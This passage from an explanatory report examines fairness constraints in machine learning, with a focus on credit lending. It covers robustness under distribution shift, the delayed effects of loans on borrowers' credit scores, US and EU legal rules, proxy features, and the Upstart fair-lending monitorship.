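Ding and colleagues didn't test constrained training, but it can have the same problem. Suppose a model accepts 60% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates, whatever their group. In a state where half of each group are graduates, it accepts 40% of each group. In another state, where 60% of group A and 30% of group B are graduates, the same model accepts 44% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points.

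Fairness was much more stable over time. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014, including some constrained with exponentiated gradient, and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly over the four years, but the gaps between groups stayed almost constant, with or without fairness methods. However, four years without a major disruption is a fairly mild test, and a national average can hide changes in individual states.

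The developer also has to decide whether to fit one model for the country or one for each state. The table shows national accuracy and the gap in selection rates between white and Black people under both approaches.

| Method | One national model: accuracy | Gap | Separate state models: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned description that hides the group | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
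| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Separate models were about one point more accurate, and thresholds still almost closed the gap. A national gap of zero can hide large local gaps, for example if white people have the higher selection rate in some states and Black people in others. Equalising selection rates with thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

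Changing the definition of the label can matter as much as changing the place. The usual Adult task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, when 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other cut-offs, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at around $25,000 than at around $50,000. With exponentiated gradient, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose, even though the method still constrained selection rates.

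### Guarantees for changed conditions

Some newer methods aim to keep a model within a fairness limit when the population changes. Sharma and colleagues describe one by Giguere and colleagues (2022). The developer states how far a demographic group's share of the population might rise or fall, and the method returns a model that should remain fair anywhere in that range.

In the graduate example, group B's selection rate is 20% plus 0.4 times its percentage of graduates. If the developer expects that percentage to be between 30% and 60%, the selection rate could be anywhere from 32% to 44%, and the guarantee requires the model to meet the limit at both ends. The guarantee covers only the changes the developer has specified. It wouldn't apply if, for example, the model began accepting fewer of group B's graduates because their jobs or working hours had changed.

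Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested a harsher kind of change by training models on Adult while an attack altered numeric features, such as age and working hours, to worsen the predictions. Their constraint limited the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities to about 12 points. The table compares training on altered records with and without the constraint, under the strongest attack. A positive gap means men have the higher rate.

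| Model | Constraint | Balanced accuracy | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Logistic | Yes | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points |
| Neural network | No | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Neural network | Yes | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The constraint halved the selection rate gap even under attack, but the neural network's gap in true positive rates reversed direction and stayed about the same size. Each model had only three runs, and this gap had a standard deviation of about five points, so the logistic model's small reversal could be due to chance.

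### Effects on later credit scores

A decision can change the people it affects, which a test on past records doesn't measure. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, a default lowers it, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. The average change in a group's score is:

Σ π(x) τ(x) [g ρ(x) − d (1 − ρ(x))]

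The sum runs over all credit scores x. π(x) is the share of the group with that score, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and ρ(x) is their probability of repaying. A repayment adds g points to the score and a default subtracts d.

Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so lending is profitable only if the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. Out of every 100 people in group A, 60 have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 40 have a 40% chance. Group B has fewer good risks:

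| Chance of repaying | People per 100 in group B | Repaid if all borrow | Defaults if all borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Under demographic parity, it must lend to the same percentage of each group, and it picks the most profitable percentage, which depends on the groups' relative sizes. If group A is twice as large as group B, that percentage is 40%. If group A is nine times as large, losses on group B matter little to the bank, so it lends to 60% of both groups.

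Suppose each repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score. The table shows the average change across all members of group B, including those who don't get a loan.

| Points lost on default | No constraint, 20% get loans | Parity at 40% | Parity at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +8 | +12 | +10 |
| 100 | +7 | +8 | 0 |
| 150 | +6 | +4 | −10 |

When a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, parity helps group B at either rate. With a 100-point penalty, lending to 60% of the group produces 40 repayments and 20 defaults per 100 people, so the gains and losses cancel out. With a 150-point penalty, the same policy lowers the group's average score by 10 points, while unconstrained lending would have raised it by 6. The constraint closes the gap in selection rates in all three cases.

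Equal opportunity has a milder effect in this example. With the larger group A, the bank would lend to about 53% of group B. The average change would be +3 points instead of 0 when a default lowers a score by 100 points, and −5 instead of −10 when it lowers a score by 150. But Liu and colleagues show that neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group. If that group already has the higher true positive rate under unconstrained lending, equal opportunity can reduce the number of loans it receives.

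Unconstrained lending can't lower a group's average score in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. They also assume that a rejection doesn't affect the applicant. If being refused a loan made it harder to study or start a business, unconstrained lending would look worse and parity would look better.

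The case for a constraint is also stronger when the data are biased. If the members of group B whom the bank gives a 40% chance of repaying really have a 70% chance, lending to 60% of the group produces 46 repayments and 14 defaults. If each default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points, the group's average score rises by 2 points instead of falling by 10.

Liu and colleagues ran simulations with 301,536 credit scores from 2003, and the results agreed with the theory. The effects can therefore occur with realistic scores. However, they had to assume how much each loan would change a borrower's score, so the simulations are not evidence of what happened to real borrowers under a fairness constraint.

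They suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score gain subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, if a default lowers a borrower's score by 100 points, borrowers gain on average when their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank would aim to lend to the 40 people per 100 in group B who meet that standard, whatever group A's selection rate. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) turns this aim into a training constraint, so that the algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose later effects stay within set limits. The developer then needs data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, which the datasets in most fairness experiments don't contain.

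## Lending, where decisions may not use group membership

A lender in the United States can't set one credit threshold for Black applicants and another for white applicants, because the law prohibits credit decisions based on race. This rules out separate thresholds, the method that did best on the survey data. Constrained training needs group membership only while fitting the model, so the finished model can make decisions without it. This is the main practical reason to prefer constrained training, but Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fair Lending Model* that many lenders avoid group data even in training.

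### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The two most important federal laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all consumer credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination under these laws. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, either openly or through a deliberate proxy. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others without enough justification.

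*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes how a disparate impact case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that the lender's policy creates a disparity, and the lender then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The lender can still lose if another policy would meet the same need with less disparity. When the policy is a credit model, this "less discriminatory alternative" can be another model, and constrained training is one way to find it.

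The two doctrines can conflict because the most direct way to reduce a disparity is to treat the groups differently. A group-blind constrained model seems to avoid the conflict, since two applicants with the same features get the same decision whatever their race. The counterargument is that the developer chose the model's weights partly for their effect on racial groups. The legal status of such models is still disputed.

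### US rules in late 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator under ECOA, used to push lenders to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their credit models. In *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), it stressed the importance of testing models for disparate impact and adopting such alternatives. Examiners sometimes searched for alternatives themselves with open-source debiasing software, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025).

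The CFPB reversed its position in April 2026. Its final rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The rule took effect on July 21 (official summary in Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule*, 2026). The CFPB reasoned that the law's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

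The rule doesn't settle what ECOA itself prohibits. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's view. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in 2015.

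Lenders therefore have less reason than before to reduce disparities, and they are no freer to use group-specific thresholds. The rule also narrowed an exception for special programmes that lend to underserved groups. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule practically eliminates the for-profit programmes.

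### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the first obstacle is often data protection law, which restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 added Article 4a, which allows developers to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The processing must be strictly necessary for that purpose, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026) explains.

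A developer who meets these conditions could use ethnicity data to train a model under a fairness constraint. But discrimination law still determines whether a lender may use that data to treat applicants differently. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

### Proxies for group membership

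A group-blind model can change the groups' selection rates only through features that correlate with group membership. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how this can go wrong by simulating a company that had always hired on work experience alone. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5, so the company hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, though women tended to have longer hair.

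Lipton and colleagues trained a model on these records using the covariance constraint from Zafar and colleagues. The hiring rates became almost equal because the model gave higher scores to applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the company would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

The next table shows the same effect with invented numbers. The constrained model scores each applicant by adding 0.3 points per centimetre of hair to their years of experience, and hires anyone who scores at least 14.

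| Applicant | Experience | Hair | Ordinary model: at least 10 years | Constrained model | Thresholds: 10 years for men, 6 for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 12 years | 5 cm | Hire | Reject (13.5) | Hire |
| Woman 2 | 7 years | 30 cm | Reject | Hire (16) | Hire |
| Woman 3 | 5 years | 30 cm | Reject | Hire (14) | Reject |
| Man 1 | 13 years | 5 cm | Hire | Hire (14.5) | Hire |
| Man 2 | 12 years | 5 cm | Hire | Reject (13.5) | Hire |
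| Man 3 | 8 years | 25 cm | Reject | Hire (15.5) | Reject |

Both corrections select two women and two men. To do so, the constrained model rejects the most experienced woman and selects the least experienced one. Its hires average 8.25 years of experience, compared with 11 under group-specific thresholds.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that no group-blind model can beat the best group-specific thresholds at the same selection rates. If the other features fully reveal group membership, a flexible constrained model can match those thresholds, but it then effectively treats the groups differently, which weakens the legal case for it. If they reveal it only partly, the model changes how people are ranked within each group, as in the hair example.

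The researchers also tested the constraint on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. On the test half, the constraint changed 43 admissions to rejections, five of them for women. It raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 71.4% to 77.6% and could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy as the constraint, and to almost 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point.

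The same comparison on five public datasets gave mixed results. The ratios in the table compare the two groups' selection rates.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, constrained | Ratio, thresholds at the constrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
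| Employee attrition | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constraint improved the ratio on three datasets and slightly worsened it on the other two. On the credit card data, it lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. The ordinary model predicted default for 10% of one sex and 12% of the other, while the constrained model predicted it for 21% and 25%. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would therefore turn away about twice as many people of each sex under the constrained model. Lipton and colleagues point out that Zafar's method is only approximate, so other constraints might do better, but the limit Lipton's team proved applies to every group-blind model.

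Rewarding proxies can also distort incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of an admissions model that achieves parity by favouring subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This puts women who apply to study machine learning at a disadvantage. Similarly, a credit model could favour white applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods over Black applicants from mostly white ones.

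Hair length would be unlikely to get into a real credit model, because lenders review each feature for its connection to creditworthiness and its correlation with protected characteristics. These reviews remove the most arbitrary proxies, but a fairness constraint can still give a relevant feature more or less weight than its connection to repayment justifies.

### Profit on seven credit datasets

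In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) measured what fairness methods cost a lender. They used seven credit datasets with 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each, and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. They assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6 cents per euro lent and that a default loses between nothing and the whole loan, with an average loss of 27.5 cents per euro.

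The table shows the average change from an unconstrained model on test data. A negative reduction means the gap grew. The error rate gap combines the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Type | Profit | Reduction in selection rate gap | Reduction in error rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice Remover | Penalty | −4% | 12% | 9% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Adversarial | −14% | 9% | 3% |
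| Meta Fair Classifier | Constraint | −7% | −7% | −21% |
| Reweighting | Pre-processing | −23% | 66% | 61% |
| Reject option classification | Post-processing | −31% | 75% | 75% |

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that in-processing balances profit and fairness well, mainly because of Prejudice Remover. But they tuned its penalty weight for profit, which favours a light penalty, and the method closed only about a tenth of either gap. The table therefore doesn't show which method would earn most at the same gap. The Meta Fair Classifier, the only method that imposes a true constraint, did worse than the unconstrained model on every measure. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fairness term, because the unconstrained figures average four kinds of model while each in-processing method uses its own kind.

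The error rate measure is also flawed because it adds the two differences before taking the absolute value, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. If younger applicants had a true positive rate 10 points lower and a false positive rate 10 points higher than older ones, the measure would be zero.

Across all the methods, the best models had an error rate gap below 20 points and earned 4.9% less than the most profitable model. Eliminating the gap reduced profit by more than 35%. The 4.9% figure is probably optimistic because Kozodoi and colleagues picked the best models by their test results. A gap of nearly 20 points would also still be large. They don't report approval rates by age, so we can't tell from their averages whether younger applicants got more loans.

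### Searching for less discriminatory models

Gillis and colleagues turn the usual constrained problem around. They minimise the gap and put the limits on the lender's performance:

minimise the gap in FNR between groups, subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀)

Here f₀ is the lender's current model and f is the alternative. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, where a positive decision is a loan and a positive label means the applicant repays. A model that meets both limits should be at least as profitable as the current one.

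The method counts actual decisions, so it needs no surrogate. It gives each record a variable that equals 1 if the model misclassifies that person and 0 otherwise, and an integer programming solver then searches the possible linear models. The solver also calculates the smallest gap any linear model could achieve, so a lender can show that no better linear model exists for those records. Gillis and colleagues rule out random mixtures like those of the reductions approach, because a rejected applicant could keep reapplying until one of the models approved them.

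They ran 18 audits, covering three datasets, two types of lender model (logistic regression and random forests), and three situations. Besides the standard situation, they tested one in which the lender tightens its standards and one in which the population repays less often. They used a fifth of each dataset for the search and another fifth for testing. The table shows the logistic regression models in the standard situation. The groups are people with short and long credit histories in the FICO data, which covers home equity credit, and men and women in the other two datasets.

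| Dataset | Gap in the search data | Gap in the test data | FPR in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit | 12.3 → 0.0 points | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Adult | 0.9 → 0.0 points | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 1.2% → 1.1% |

In all 18 audits, the search found an alternative with a smaller gap, and in 15 of them the gap was still smaller on test data. The limits on the lender's performance held up much less well on test data. The false positive rate was higher than the current model's in 15 audits, and only two alternatives kept both error rates at or below the current level. The worst results came from German Credit, where the search had only 200 records and 56 features. A lender could reasonably refuse an alternative that approves nearly twice as many applicants who go on to default. Gillis and colleagues treat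 a successful search as a reason for the lender to revisit its model, not as a reason to adopt the alternative.

The law also leaves open how much performance a lender must give up. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) found that US agencies had at different times required an alternative to be "equally effective" or only "approximately" so. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB suggested alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that no purely numerical definition can work and that courts need a standard of reasonableness.

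### What lenders do in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about lenders' practices before the 2026 rule. Most described a much simpler method than constrained training, in which the lender removes one feature at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks enough without too much loss of performance. Several said the method no longer works for complex models.

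Many lenders keep race out of model development mainly because they believe that using it at any stage could legally count as disparate treatment, although Black and colleagues disagree. Some also don't let developers see fairness test results, so a developer may learn that a model needs changing but not why. One lender gave its developers a tool that estimates bias, but limited how often they could run it because repeated runs could reveal group membership indirectly.

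A few lenders went beyond removing features. One engineer's firm had used adversarial networks for debiasing and found them far more effective. Others trained up to thousands of ordinary models with different settings and picked the fairest of those within 1% to 2% of the best performance. This method uses group data only to choose between finished models, and some legal departments were willing to approve it.

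The business side can reject a fairer model even when the search finds one. Some lenders accepted no loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard developers call a difference of 0.000001 in AUROC meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, but refused a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

Lenders also rarely know applicants' race outside the mortgage market, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates can hide part of a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are equal in size, and the estimates are right for a random 80% of each. The measured rates are then 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. With the same error rate, a model that met a 5-point limit on the estimated groups could have a true gap of about 8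 points.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, propose a method for cases where nobody has recorded group membership. It estimates each person's probability of belonging to each hidden cluster in the features and penalises predictions that depend on those probabilities. They report smaller disparities on the Adult and COMPAS datasets and a set of heart records, but did not test the method on credit data, where the clusters might not match the groups that the law protects.

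### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented case is Upstart, a company whose AI model lenders use to assess applicants for personal loans. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's fair lending work from 2020 to 2024 at the request of two advocacy groups. In its second report, in 2021, the firm found large and statistically significant differences in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The comparison didn't adjust for creditworthiness, so the differences alone didn't show a violation, but they were enough to require a search for alternatives.

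By September 2022, Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, had identified what would probably have been a viable less discriminatory model. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended repeating the search on the new version. The final report, in March 2024, found no differences in pricing and no close proxies for protected characteristics, but it found differences in approvals for Black applicants. Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, but not a less discriminatory model it proposed, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

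The two sides disagreed about what counts as equal performance. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) reports that Upstart said the change would make its model less accurate. Relman Colfax wanted to account for the uncertainty in performance estimates. For example, if the current model's AUROC is 0.700 with a margin of error of 0.010, the data can't show that an alternative with 0.698 is worse. Requiring exact equality would rule out that alternative over a difference that may be due to chance.

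In *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, Upstart has since described adversarial training as its way of finding alternatives. Its *2024 Access to Credit Report* states that its model could approve more applicants than a "traditional" credit model. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of any debiasing from the effects of other differences between the two models. Neither the monitor's findings nor Upstart's show whether training the model for fairness improved outcomes for Black applicants. To find out, a lender could randomly assign applicants to otherwise identical models trained with and without debiasing, then compare each group's approvals, interest rates and defaults.
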